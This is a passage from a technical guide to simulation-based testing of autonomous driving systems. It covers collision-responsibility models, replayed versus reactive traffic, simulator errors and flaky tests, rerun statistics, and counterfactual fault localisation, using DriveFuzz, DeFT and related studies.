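The cut-in counts from the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. Multiplying the regulation's formula by the closing speed gives *AuthSim*'s simplified formula, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

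The regulation's guidance describes the reference driver in more detail. The driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. Braking then increases over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other vehicle starts to drift. This gap is not directly comparable with the formula's 11.8 metres, because it is measured from an earlier moment.

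A reference driver gives every manufacturer the same published numbers to meet. However, this one reacts only by braking, and the guidance covers a small set of motorway situations, so a tester cannot use it unchanged for a left turn in a city. People also disagree about how good the reference driver should be. A system with lidar and no need to move a foot to the brake pedal can react faster than a person, so a tester who applied a standard based on human reactions would excuse some collisions that the system could easily have prevented.

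### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The methods so far mostly consider the last few seconds before contact. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a broader set of rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, defines safe distances and how each road user must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

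v × t + ½pt² + (v + pt)²/(2a) − u²/(2b),

or zero if the result is negative. The following car travels at v and may accelerate at up to p during its reaction time t, after which it must brake at a rate of at least a. The car ahead travels at u and may brake as hard as b. With p set to zero, this is the following-distance formula from *SanDRA*.

To assign responsibility, the tester finds the moment when the situation first became dangerous, meaning that the cars were too close both lengthwise and sideways. The tester then checks whether each car responded as the model requires. A following car that gets too close must brake, and a car that moves sideways towards another must stop that movement.

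Take a tested vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, 12 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, neither car accelerates, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 10 + 33.3 − 18.75 ≈ 24.6 metres, so the 12-metre gap is unsafe. If the car ahead now brakes fully, the tested vehicle will hit it. How the gap arose determines who is responsible:

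- The tested vehicle had been catching up with a car in its own lane and did not brake when the gap fell below 24.6 metres. It is responsible.
- The other car had just cut in from the next lane, and the tested vehicle started braking within half a second. The other car is responsible.

Both cases end with the tested vehicle's front hitting the back of the other car. The five geometric classes depend only on the final positions and movements, so both cases fall into the same class.

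The model still requires the tester to choose values. If the tester assumes that the following car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared while reacting and that the car ahead can brake at 8, the safe distance increases from 24.6 to 32.9 metres. A 28-metre gap is safe under the first set of values but too short under the second. The tester should therefore record the values on the decision sheet before the campaign starts.

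Besides setting following distances, the rules require drivers to take care where visibility is limited. Right of way depends on others giving it, so having it does not excuse driving into someone who fails to yield. Drivers must also avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a driving system should take evasive action when it has enough time, even if the other driver has broken the rules. They make this argument about two types of collision that they did not attribute to Apollo. In one, another vehicle crossed a double yellow line and drove towards Apollo, which continued forward until they collided.

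### Replayed and reactive traffic

How other road users behave in the simulator can affect the number of collisions more than the choice of responsibility rule does. Many tests replay traffic recorded on real roads. The recorded vehicles keep to their original paths and speeds even when the tested vehicle drives differently from the car that made the recording. If the tested vehicle is slower than that car was, the vehicle behind may hit it.

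Li, Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by turning recorded drives into simulated scenes and testing four driving systems on 55 of them. They ran each scene with replayed traffic and again with reactive traffic from the same starting state. Reactive vehicles follow their recorded paths and speeds but brake when something blocks the way. There were 656 pairs of runs in total, some with slightly altered starting positions and speeds.

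| Driving system | Responsible: replayed | Responsible: reactive | Not responsible: replayed | Not responsible: reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions for which the tested vehicle was not responsible fell from about 30% of runs with replayed traffic to 1% with reactive traffic. Nearly all of those in replayed traffic were rear-end collisions. The tested vehicle had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the previous two seconds in only 6% of them, so sudden braking does not explain most of these crashes. In a typical case, the tested vehicle drove more slowly than the recorded car, and the vehicle behind hit it after 5.75 seconds. With reactive traffic, the vehicle behind slowed down, and the run reached its 12-second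 limit.

The evidence is weaker for collisions where the tested vehicle was responsible. They increased from 113 to 139, and replay undercounts them, according to the paper's abstract. However, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 10, so the data are also consistent with no change. An increase would be plausible, because a rear-end collision that ends a run early can prevent a later crash.

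A responsibility filter removes most of the misleading collisions from replayed traffic, but it cannot show what would have happened afterwards. Reactive traffic lets the run continue, but the simulated vehicles may avoid collisions that real drivers would not. They do not change lanes, and Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test how closely their behaviour matches real traffic. If they always brake in time, a driving system that often stops without reason may appear safer than it is.

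The researchers also checked whether the simulated camera views were still reliable at the moment of each collision. In reactive traffic, the views met the researchers' standard in 64% of the collisions for which the tested vehicle was responsible. They reported the other 36% separately because a poor image could have misled the driving system.

DriveFuzz uses some road users that respond to traffic and others that ignore it, so changing the mix can change the number of collisions even if the driving system stays the same.

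### Four disputed entries in the DriveFuzz table

In bugs 13 and 14 in Autoware, and 26 and 27 in Behavior Agent, the driving system made no attempt to avoid an approaching vehicle, and the two collided. The vehicle comes from the side in 13 and 26, and from behind in 14 and 27. (A later table in the paper swaps these descriptions.) Kim and colleagues found all four bugs using road users that either ignored traffic or performed aggressive manoeuvres. They classify the bugs as missing features, and developers had not confirmed any of them when the paper appeared.

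The argument for counting these collisions as bugs is that the driving systems had the information they needed to react. The lidar covers all directions, and perception recognised the approaching vehicles before the collisions. The planners did not respond to those vehicles because they considered only objects in front when revising the path. A careful human driver who saw a car approaching would try to brake, speed up or steer away if there was room. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a driver who can safely prevent a crash must do so, even if someone else caused the danger.

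Kim and colleagues also make a security argument, that an attacker can trigger these failures by driving a vehicle of any model or colour at the tested vehicle from the side or from behind. This argument is weaker. An attacker can ram a human-driven car in the same way, so the ease of the attack does not show that the driving system has a defect.

However, the driver behind is normally expected to keep a safe distance, and the specific collision requirements in UN Regulation 157 concern vehicles and pedestrians in front. Evasive action can also create a new danger. Suppose the tested vehicle is waiting at a red light and a car approaches from behind at 20 mph (8.9 metres per second), which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a speed limit for other vehicles. If the tested vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it can match the other car's speed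 before contact, as long as the gap was at least 17.8 metres. By then it will have travelled 13.3 metres, probably through the red light and into the junction. Staying still may be the better choice, even though the collision was physically avoidable.

The case for a bug is stronger when the other vehicle comes from the side. At 5 metres per second, the tested vehicle needs only 4.6 metres to react and stop, so it can often let a crossing car pass by braking in its own lane. Any driving system intended for junctions should be able to do this. Braking does not always help, because if the tested vehicle is already in the other vehicle's path, it may stop directly in front of it. The published table gives neither the distances nor the speeds for these collisions, so readers cannot tell whether braking would have prevented them.

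A tester with the recordings could settle each case by finding when perception first detected the other vehicle, then rerunning the scenario with braking, acceleration or steering from that moment. If one of these prevents the collision without breaking a traffic rule or endangering anyone else, the tested vehicle could have avoided it safely. Whether the missing response is a bug or a limitation then depends on what the developers claimed and what the decision sheet requires. If no safe response exists, the collision is not evidence of a defect, even if the planner ignores everything behind the tested vehicle.

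The decision also affects the evidence for DriveFuzz's search method. In the six-hour comparison, the average of 19 misbehaviours found with the driving score came from bugs 12, 13 and 14. Bug 12 is a clear planning error: Autoware detects a vehicle cutting in from the side but does not stop. The other two are disputed. The paper does not state how many of the 19 came from each bug, so readers cannot tell whether the score helped to find more collisions for which Autoware was responsible.

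## Ruling out the simulator and the test set-up

A collision that the tested vehicle should have prevented can still have a cause outside the driving system. While debugging failures of Autoware and Behavior Agent, Kim and colleagues traced three to errors in the CARLA simulator. In one, CARLA did not properly apply the driving system's commands. In another, a map included a blocked dead end as a valid lane. They describe the third only as an occasionally inconsistent simulation result. All three first looked like ordinary misbehaviour, so checking the simulator and the set-up before debugging the driving software can save hours.

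### The scenario that actually ran

The simulator may not have run the scenario the fuzzer specified. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it placed. If the scenario file specifies five vehicles and CARLA places four, a rerun with all five is a different test. The tester can detect this by comparing the objects in the first frame with the scenario file. The tester should also confirm that everything had loaded before the drive began, as DriveFuzz requires.

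The tester can also run the route without other road users. If the car still fails, traffic was not necessary for the failure, and the tester can concentrate on the route, the map and the driving system.

Settings in the test software can also differ from those in its documentation. Yang, Zhou and Chen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, report that DriveFuzz's default immobility limit is 20 seconds, although the DriveFuzz paper gives 60. Anyone who runs DriveFuzz with its defaults and relies on the paper would assume that a 25-second halt it flagged had lasted at least a minute. The record of each run should therefore include the values the program actually used.

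### Commands that the simulator did not apply

In the first CARLA error, Autoware was steering the tested car through a left turn at a junction. The car turned too little to follow the planned path, kept accelerating and crashed into a building. A steering defect in Autoware would have been a reasonable guess, since Autoware's default settings also made the car cut across kerbs in sharp right turns.

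The recorded commands ruled this out. As the car ran wide, Autoware commanded it to steer further and further left. Autoware had detected the deviation and its commands were in the correct direction, but the car did not respond properly.

A rough calculation can reveal such a mismatch. At low speed and with good grip, a car's turn rate in radians per second is about

speed × tan(steering angle) ÷ wheelbase.

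A car travelling at 5 metres per second, with its front wheels at a steering angle of 15 degrees and a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) of 2.7 metres, should turn at about 28 degrees per second. If the recording shows only 10 degrees per second, something between the steering command and the road has reduced the turn rate.

A slippery puddle could explain some cases of this error, since DriveFuzz adds puddles that are invisible in the recording. It can't explain all of them, because the bug table lists the error under all four of DriveFuzz's strategies for changing scenarios, and only one of those strategies adds puddles.

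The software that passes commands from Autoware to CARLA could also be responsible, for example if it converts steering angles wrongly. Logging each command as it leaves Autoware and as it reaches CARLA would show whether CARLA received the right value. The tester can also disconnect the driving system and send the car a fixed steering command. Kim and colleagues do not describe either test, but CARLA's developers confirmed the error, which supports the diagnosis.

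### A dead end marked as a valid lane

A failure can be repeatable without being a bug in the driving system. The car got stuck in the dead end behind the gas tanks only when the planner chose a route through it, but on that route it would probably get stuck every time.

Testers can check for this kind of error before a campaign by comparing the lanes in each map with the simulator's list of solid objects. Any lane that an object blocks needs correcting. If a failure has already occurred, they can remove the blocked lane from the map and run the scenario again.

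The wrong map explains why the car entered the dead end, but not fully why it stayed there. Real roads close too, and Kim and colleagues point out that an out-of-date map could mislead a real vehicle in the same way. If the developers claim that their system can find a way around a blocked road, the tester should record both the map error and the failure to reroute. When the paper appeared, CARLA's developers had confirmed the other two errors but not the map error.

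### Clocks

A simulator may need more than a second to compute one second of driving. This causes errors if the driving system uses the computer's clock. Suppose the simulation runs at half speed and the car travels 10 metres in one simulated second. Two seconds pass on the computer's clock, so a driving system that calculates speed from changes in position gets 5 metres per second instead of 10. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the system would allow 2.1 metres for stopping when the car needs 8.3.

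DriveFuzz avoids this by making the driving system use the simulator's time. The tester can check that this works by comparing the time stamps on the sensor data, the commands and the simulator's frames. Even with a shared clock, messages can arrive in a different order from one run to the next.

### Why identical scenarios can end differently

Testers often fix the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. This can make the traffic lights and other vehicles behave the same way in every run, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as further sources of variation.

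The driving system also adds variation between runs. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo and Autoware, whose modules run separately and exchange messages. They found that the planners in both systems are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. However, the messages that have reached the planner when it starts work can differ from run to run.

In an invented example, a module reports the car's position every 10 milliseconds. In one run, a report arrives just before the planner starts. In the next run, the same report arrives just after, so the planner uses the previous one. At 10 metres per second, the positions in the two reports differ by 10 centimetres. If the planner requires a gap of 20 metres to change lanes, it may calculate 19.95 metres in the first run and 20.05 in the second, and change lanes only in the second. The sensors then record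 different scenes, and the runs differ more and more.

Huai and colleagues describe a real case in which Apollo had to pass a stationary car near a junction where another vehicle was waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, Apollo stopped well behind the waiting vehicle and avoided a collision. In other runs, it planned to drive alongside the waiting vehicle, turned left from a lane for traffic going straight, and hit it.

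### How often results change

Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged software. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how common this is by running random tests ten times each in five set-ups. Each set-up had 1,000 tests, except for the slow Transfuser, which had 100. The table gives the percentage of tests that both passed and failed within the ten runs.

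| Driving system and simulator | Left its lane | Too close to a vehicle | Too close to a static object or pavement | Missed its destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot, CARLA | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| Pylot, CARLA | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfuser, CARLA | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's autopilot, BeamNG | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG's autopilot, BeamNG, one car on a single-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

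Amini and colleagues got these results even after fixing CARLA's random seeds, the initial state of its traffic lights and the types of other vehicles. They also ran both simulators in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the connected program before each step.

"Too close" in the table means within half a metre, so a test counts as flaky if the car passes another at 49 centimetres in one run and 51 in the next. The percentages for actual contact could be quite different. Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is more prone to flaky results than CARLA, but the comparison also involves two different autopilots, and they could not fix the types of other vehicles in BeamNG. The task also matters a lot, since the same simulator and autopilot produced very few flaky tests on an empty single-lane road (last row).

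*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) also found a large difference between simulators, with 31.3% of benchmark scenarios potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), the causes identified in that study included unintended variation from simulator bugs and the rendering engine. MetaDrive simplifies the sensors and vehicle motion to run faster, so its repeatable results are not necessarily more realistic.

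### How many reruns are enough

If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance that it appears at least once in n reruns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a failure with a 30% chance per run, nine reruns give 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96, or 96%. Rarer failures need many more:

| Chance of failure in each run | Chance of seeing it in nine reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 5 |
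| 30% | 96% | 9 |
| 10% | 61% | 29 |
| 5% | 37% | 59 |
| 1% | 9% | 299 |

The original failure should not count towards the total, because it is the reason the tester chose the scenario. Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 scenarios once, each with a 1% chance of failing. It will report about ten failures, and rerunning each failed scenario nine times will reproduce only about one of them.

The formula also requires the runs to be independent. If an overloaded computer delays messages, every rerun on it may fail for the same reason. Kim and colleagues ran four simulations at once on one server, each with its own graphics card. On a shared server like that, at least some reruns should be done with nothing else running.

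The invented decision sheet requires the misbehaviour to recur in at least two of three reruns. A failure with a 30% chance per run would meet that rule only 22% of the time. With nine reruns, the chance of seeing it at least twice is 80%. At DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run, nine reruns take about 22 minutes, while analysing an accident by hand takes hours.

A team that cannot rerun every test could start with those whose results are most likely to vary. Amini and colleagues trained models to predict which tests these are after a single run, though the predictions do not identify the cause. For Pylot, the model found 76% of the tests whose measurements varied noticeably, and 92% of the tests it flagged did vary.

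### Failures that do not recur

A failure that does not recur in nine reruns could still come from a rare defect in the driving system rather than a simulator error. If the failure had a 28% chance of occurring in each run, all nine reruns would still pass about 5% of the time. A few reruns could easily miss behaviour like the Apollo collision at the red light.

Amini and colleagues watched the recordings of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. In one, the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. Eleven involved unstable movement, such as a car that suddenly began to spin. The other 28 showed ordinary differences in driving, including collisions that happened in only some runs. The researchers recommend excluding only the physically impossible case. Unstable movement could come from the controller or the simulated physics, so it needs further investigation.

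*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and left them out of its dataset. This is reasonable when the aim is to train a model on consistent results, but in a search for bugs it would discard intermittent defects. A better choice is to classify an intermittent failure as undecided and keep the full recording, which may be enough to reproduce the decision that led to the failure.

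### Repeating the planner's decision with DeFT

DeFT, the tool that Huai and colleagues developed, turns a recorded run into repeatable tests of the planner. One way to capture the planner's inputs is to add recording code to the planner itself. When the researchers tried this, it slowed planning by about 23%, which could change the timing they wanted to study. DeFT therefore works from messages that the modules already exchange:

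1. It records these messages during an ordinary run, along with every trajectory that the planner produces.
2. For each trajectory, it estimates when the planner read its inputs. This must have been after the message that triggered the planner and before the trajectory appeared.
3. It selects the route, position, traffic-light and prediction messages that the planner probably used. Newer messages are more likely, but the newest may have arrived too late. The planner also cannot go back to an older message after using a newer one of the same type.
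4. It runs the planner alone on the selected inputs, in their original order, and compares the new trajectories with the recorded ones.

If a new trajectory is close enough to the original, DeFT keeps the input as a planning test.

Huai and colleagues tested this on 6,158 Apollo scenarios from eight generators, including DriveFuzz. A collision occurred in 658 of them. When they reran those scenarios nine times, between 564 and 598 of the collisions recurred in each round, and 471 recurred in all nine.

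These figures suggest that the collisions fall into two groups. If each had the same 88% chance of recurring in each round, only about 208 would have recurred in all nine. In fact, 471 did, so most collisions were stable. The remaining 187 were much less stable, with between 50% and 68% of them recurring in any one round.

The planning tests were far more repeatable. They reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 recorded trajectories exactly, or 97%, while an ordinary rerun reproduced an average of 1,116. For all 658 collisions, they reproduced the faulty trajectory every time. Reproducing it took 44% to 78% less time, depending on the generator, than rerunning full scenarios until the collision recurred. In a smaller check on Autoware, at least three-quarters of the trajectories matched their originals almost exactly.

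DeFT reproduces the plan rather than the collision, and treats a trajectory as faulty if following it would have led to a collision. This judgement relies on hindsight. A trajectory may be sensible when the planner produces it but still lead to a collision if a pedestrian changes direction two seconds later.

The planner's input may also be wrong. If perception reports a van in the wrong place, the planning test will repeat the mistake because it uses the same bad data. Reproducing the plan therefore helps locate the responsible component but does not prove that the planner is defective. In the CARLA steering error, the planned path was sound but the car failed to follow it, so a planning test would shift the search away from the planner.

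### Comparing two simulators

Running a failed scenario in a second simulator can show whether the failure depends on the first simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that results should be more reliable when two simulators agree on them. The tester must first check that both run the same scenario, for example by comparing the paths of the other road users.

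*SimFusion* measures agreement between detailed and simplified simulators. The researchers ran Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplies the true positions of obstacles. They ran FrenetiX, a motion planner, in BeamNG.tech and in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator. Across 592 scenarios, the detailed and simplified simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

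Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, since only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. At 78.5% agreement, 1,000 scenarios would include 215 that failed in only one simulator and 17 that failed in both. Only about 7% of those 232 scenarios would therefore have failed in both.

The paper is inconsistent about the disagreements. According to its text, the simplified simulators mostly missed failures that the detailed ones found, but its precision and recall figures imply that the reverse was more common. Either way, a failure that disappears in the second simulator is not necessarily caused by an error in the first. The simple simulator used with Autoware Mini bypasses lidar-based obstacle detection, so a real perception defect would disappear there too. Agreement between simulators does not rule out a set-up error either, because both might use the same incorrect map or vehicle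 setting.

SimFusion saves time by learning from these comparisons to predict when two simulators will agree, and sending those scenarios to the faster one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone for the same time, and all of them were confirmed in the detailed simulator. However, of the sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one in the emergency-braking study, and 16% did in the FrenetiX study. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a failure.

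None of these percentages measures how often a simulated failure would occur on a real road. SimFusion treats the detailed simulator as correct, and the study includes no road tests, although both driving systems have been installed in research vehicles. Showing that the failures transfer to real cars would require running matching scenarios on a test track and comparing the car's movements and sensor data with the simulation. Kim and colleagues planned to reproduce the bugs they found in a real vehicle, but all the results in their paper come from CARLA.

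## Why a driving failure is hard to trace to one cause

Suppose a collision recurs in reruns, the tested vehicle should have prevented it, and the simulator and set-up were not at fault. The cause then lies in the driving system, but it is hard to tell from the collision which part failed. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, list four ways a car can hit the vehicle ahead: perception fails to detect that vehicle, prediction does not foresee that it will brake sharply, the planner does not respond, or the control module brakes too late. The oracle reports the same collision in all four cases.

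### Counterfactual causes

An error is a *counterfactual cause* of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. A tester can check this in a simulator by correcting that one error, leaving everything else as it was and running the scenario again. To correct the error, the tester has to replace the component's wrong output with the correct one, which the simulator can often supply. Deleting the output does not work, because the next component needs it and would fail in a new way.

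Wan and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The system detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but treated her as stationary. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, she was in the vehicle's lane, and the system planned a path around her as if she were a stationary object. It recognised the emergency only at 1.2 seconds. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict where she was going.

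The vehicle followed its planned path, which rules out the control module. That leaves at least two possible causes: perception classified the woman who was killed inconsistently, and the system did not keep her earlier positions when the classification changed. Correcting either one alone may have been enough to prevent her death, and different teams might be responsible for the two corrections.

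Conditions that nobody would call defects also count as causes under the counterfactual test. For example, there would have been no collision without the pedestrian. A tester therefore also needs to show that the suspected component did something it should not have done.

It is hardest to establish whether the planner caused a failure, because the simulator can supply a van's true position but there is no single correct path around the van. A planner that never exceeded walking pace would prevent most collisions, so using it for comparison would make planning a cause of most collisions. Wan and colleagues instead give the planner correct information, have the car follow its plan exactly, and attribute the failure to planning if it still occurs.

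### When two errors contribute

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The perception module fails to detect the pedestrian, and the control module has a separate defect that delays braking by a second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in 8.3 metres without the delay and 18.3 metres with it. Correcting only the perception error does not prevent the collision, because the car brakes too late, and correcting only the control defect does not prevent it either, because the planner never issues a braking command. Neither error therefore passes the counterfactual test, although each is a serious defect.

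Other errors cause harm only in combination. Suppose the same car approaches a stationary van. Perception overstates the distance by 1.5 metres, and a planner setting puts the car's braking at 7 metres per second squared when it is really 6. The planner calculates a stopping distance of 7.1 metres and adds a 2-metre margin, so it starts braking at a reported distance of 9.1 metres. The true distance is then only 7.6 metres, and the car hits the van at about 10 km/h. Correcting only the distance would stop the car 0.8 metres short of the van, and correcting only the braking value would stop it 0.5 metres short.

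| Corrected before the rerun | Missed pedestrian and delayed brakes | Wrong distance and wrong braking value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Collision | Collision |
| Perception only | Collision | No collision |
| The other error only | Collision | No collision |
| Both | No collision | No collision |

A tester who corrects only one component at a time can misread both cases. Wan and colleagues' procedure first checks planning, then replaces the output of each of the other components in turn. In the pedestrian example, it would not identify any component as the cause. In the van example, it would stop after identifying perception, leaving the wrong braking value in the system. The car would then pass the test with more than half of its safety margin used up.

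Testing every combination of suspected errors avoids these mistakes, but the number of runs doubles with each added error. Two errors require four runs, and ten require 1,024, which would take about 43 hours at DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run. Intermittent failures take even longer to test because each combination must be run several times.

### When a later module could have compensated

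A 3-metre margin would have prevented the collision with the van even with both errors. By the counterfactual test, the 2-metre margin is therefore also a cause, although it may have been a reasonable choice.

Driving systems absorb many errors in this way. Wan and colleagues note that a missed detection at long range may have no effect on the drive, and that object tracking can make up for some detection errors. A run can therefore pass even when perception is wrong. When a run fails, every later module that could have absorbed the error is a possible cause.

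Written requirements for each module help to settle which module is at fault. If perception must be accurate to within 1 metre and the planner must tolerate errors of that size, a 1.5-metre perception error breaches the requirements, but a planner that leaves a 2-metre margin does not. Without such requirements, the perception team can argue for a larger margin and the planning team for better measurements, and either change would prevent the collision.

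### Bug 15: two modules ignore the size of the car

In bug 15 in the DriveFuzz table, Autoware detected a stationary road user partly blocking a junction, but started its turn and hit the road user with the edge of the bumper. Autoware's perception measured the distance to the obstacle from the centre of the tested vehicle, treating the vehicle as a point. The planner used this distance to check whether the obstacle blocked its path, and also did not account for the vehicle's size.

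A turn makes the omission worse because the front of a car swings outwards. For example, a car might be 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, with 2.7 metres between the axles and equal overhangs. On a straight road, its sides are 0.9 metres from its centre's path. If the middle of its rear axle follows a circle of 6-metre radius, its outer front corner passes about 1.6 metres outside the centre's path. The car would clear an obstacle 1.2 metres from the centre's path by 30 centimetres on a straight road, but would hit one that far outside the path in the turn.

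Kim and colleagues repeated the scenario with the obstacle at different distances from the vehicle's starting point. The collision occurred when the distance was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres, a range of 66 centimetres. Moving the obstacle by a metre therefore removes the failure without any change to Autoware, which makes the obstacle's position a counterfactual cause of the collision even though it is not a defect.

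The table lists the bug under planning, while the text of the paper describes it as a combination of problems in perception and planning. Neither repair appears in the paper, and the developers had not confirmed the bug when it was published. Three reruns would help to decide between the two descriptions, one with each module corrected and one with both:

- If only the planner's correction is needed, measuring from the centre may be a harmless convention that the planner failed to take into account.
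- If either correction is enough, the collision required both errors.
- If only the two corrections together are enough, each error could cause the collision without the other.

The first result seems most likely. Given the point the distance is measured from, a planner can account for the car's shape throughout the turn. Perception could measure from the bumper instead, but that would give the bumper's distance only at the car's present position, not halfway round the bend.

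### Bug 17: a setting creates the situation that perception mishandles

Bug 17 is the configuration error that made Autoware cut across the kerb in sharp right turns. Autoware's controller steers along a curve towards a look-ahead point, which is some distance ahead on the planned path. The default minimum for this distance was too large for a tight bend at low speed.

Suppose the car is 4 metres from a right-angled corner and the look-ahead distance is 6 metres. The controller aims at a point on the new road about 4.5 metres beyond the corner, so the car starts turning immediately and cuts across the inside of the corner. With a look-ahead distance of 3 metres, the car would still be driving straight.

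The setting made the car leave its planned path, which gave perception an unusual view. Perception then failed to identify the objects in front of the car, and the car hit fences or street lights. The order of events is clearer here than in bug 15. Correcting the setting would keep the car off the kerb and prevent both the perception failure and the collision, so the setting is the root cause.

Correcting perception alone might let the car stop before the fence, but the car would still cross the edge of the lane. The setting is therefore a cause of both the lane violation and the collision, while perception can be a cause only of the collision. A tester who names a cause needs to state which misbehaviour it explains.

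Perception may also have contributed to the failure. A tester could check by putting the same fence in front of a car that is following its lane. If perception misses the fence there too, the system has a second defect, which correcting the look-ahead distance would only hide.

### How the closed loop hides the faulty code

In ordinary software, *spectrum-based fault localisation* can often narrow the search to a few lines. It records which lines each test executes and ranks them by how strongly they are associated with failure. A common formula, called Tarantula, is

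suspicion = f/(f + p),

where f is the share of failing tests that execute the line and p is the share of passing tests that do. If all failing tests but only 10% of passing tests execute a line, its score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. In a driving system most modules run in every scenario, as Shaw and colleagues point out. A line that every test executes scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 whether it is correct or not.

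Treating each call to a module as a separate test would give more detail, but the oracle gives only one verdict for the whole drive. A module that runs ten times a second is called 600 to 1,200 times in a scenario lasting one or two minutes. If 20 of 600 calls produced a bad path, marking all 600 as failures would mislabel 580. Marking every call in a successful drive as a pass would also be wrong, because later modules may have compensated for some errors. The run also usually continues after a faulty call, unlike a program that crashes on an illegal memory access.

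The loop also complicates the counterfactual test. Suppose a tester corrects a small position error early in a drive, and the car reaches a junction half a second later. A van crossing at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres in that time, so it may already be out of the way. The collision disappears, but the position error may have had nothing to do with the planner's failure to brake for the van. The tester can check this by leaving the position error in place and delaying the car's start by half a second. If that also removes the collision, the change in timing is enough to explain why it disappeared.

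Even after a tester finds the right module, the fault may not be in a single line. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 499 bugs that developers had fixed in Apollo and Autoware. The largest group, 139 bugs, were incorrectly implemented algorithms, and fixing one took an average of 104 lines of code.

Repairs also show how functions are spread across modules. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied 1,331 earlier and later fixes in the same two systems. Developers changed obstacle avoidance in the planner 98 times, obstacle prediction 30 times and object detection 29 times. About 6.5% of the repair patterns concerned how modules work together. The study included only fixes to a single file, so it probably underrepresents bugs like number 15, which may need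 changes in two modules.

### Missing features

When a missing feature causes a driving failure, there is no faulty code to find. The tester can still ask whether adding the feature would prevent the failure, but several different additions might prevent it.

Bug 29 in Behavior Agent is an example of a failure that is hard to trace to one cause. When the wheels slip in a puddle, the car moves more slowly than expected, so the controller keeps increasing the torque to reach its target speed. When the tyres grip again on dry road, the car lurches forward and loses control. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the absence of electronic stability control and list it under actuation. A controller that reduced torque as soon as the wheels slipped might prevent the same failure without full stability control.

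In bug 28, Behavior Agent misses a point on its route and attempts impossible manoeuvres to return to it, because it cannot plan a new path while driving. The table lists this under planning, but a controller that followed the original path more closely might never miss the point. A lack of evasive manoeuvres is also hard to assign to one component. The component at fault depends on which one the design makes responsible for the function, and a recording of the failure cannot show that.

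### Unsafe settings

The look-ahead distance is one of many settings in a driving system. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted 1,943 configuration options in Apollo and 2,475 in Autoware. Of the 197 numerical options in Apollo's planning file, only 15 had any limits in the code, and some of those were as loose as "greater than 1".

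The tool *ConfVE* reruns scenarios from other test generators with altered settings and looks for violations that differ from those in ten runs with the default settings. It changes one option at a time and further develops the configurations that produce the most violations and the most varied ones. In one case, it raised Apollo's penalty on acceleration from 1.0 to 8,988.8, and the car changed lanes so slowly that it straddled the lane boundary for too long.

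Some option values stop a module from working, so the car never leaves its starting position and no other setting can have a visible effect. The paper calls this masking. To reduce it, ConfVE narrows an option's range whenever one of its values stops a module. For example, if the default is 1 and a value of 5,000 stops a module, ConfVE no longer tries values above 5,000.

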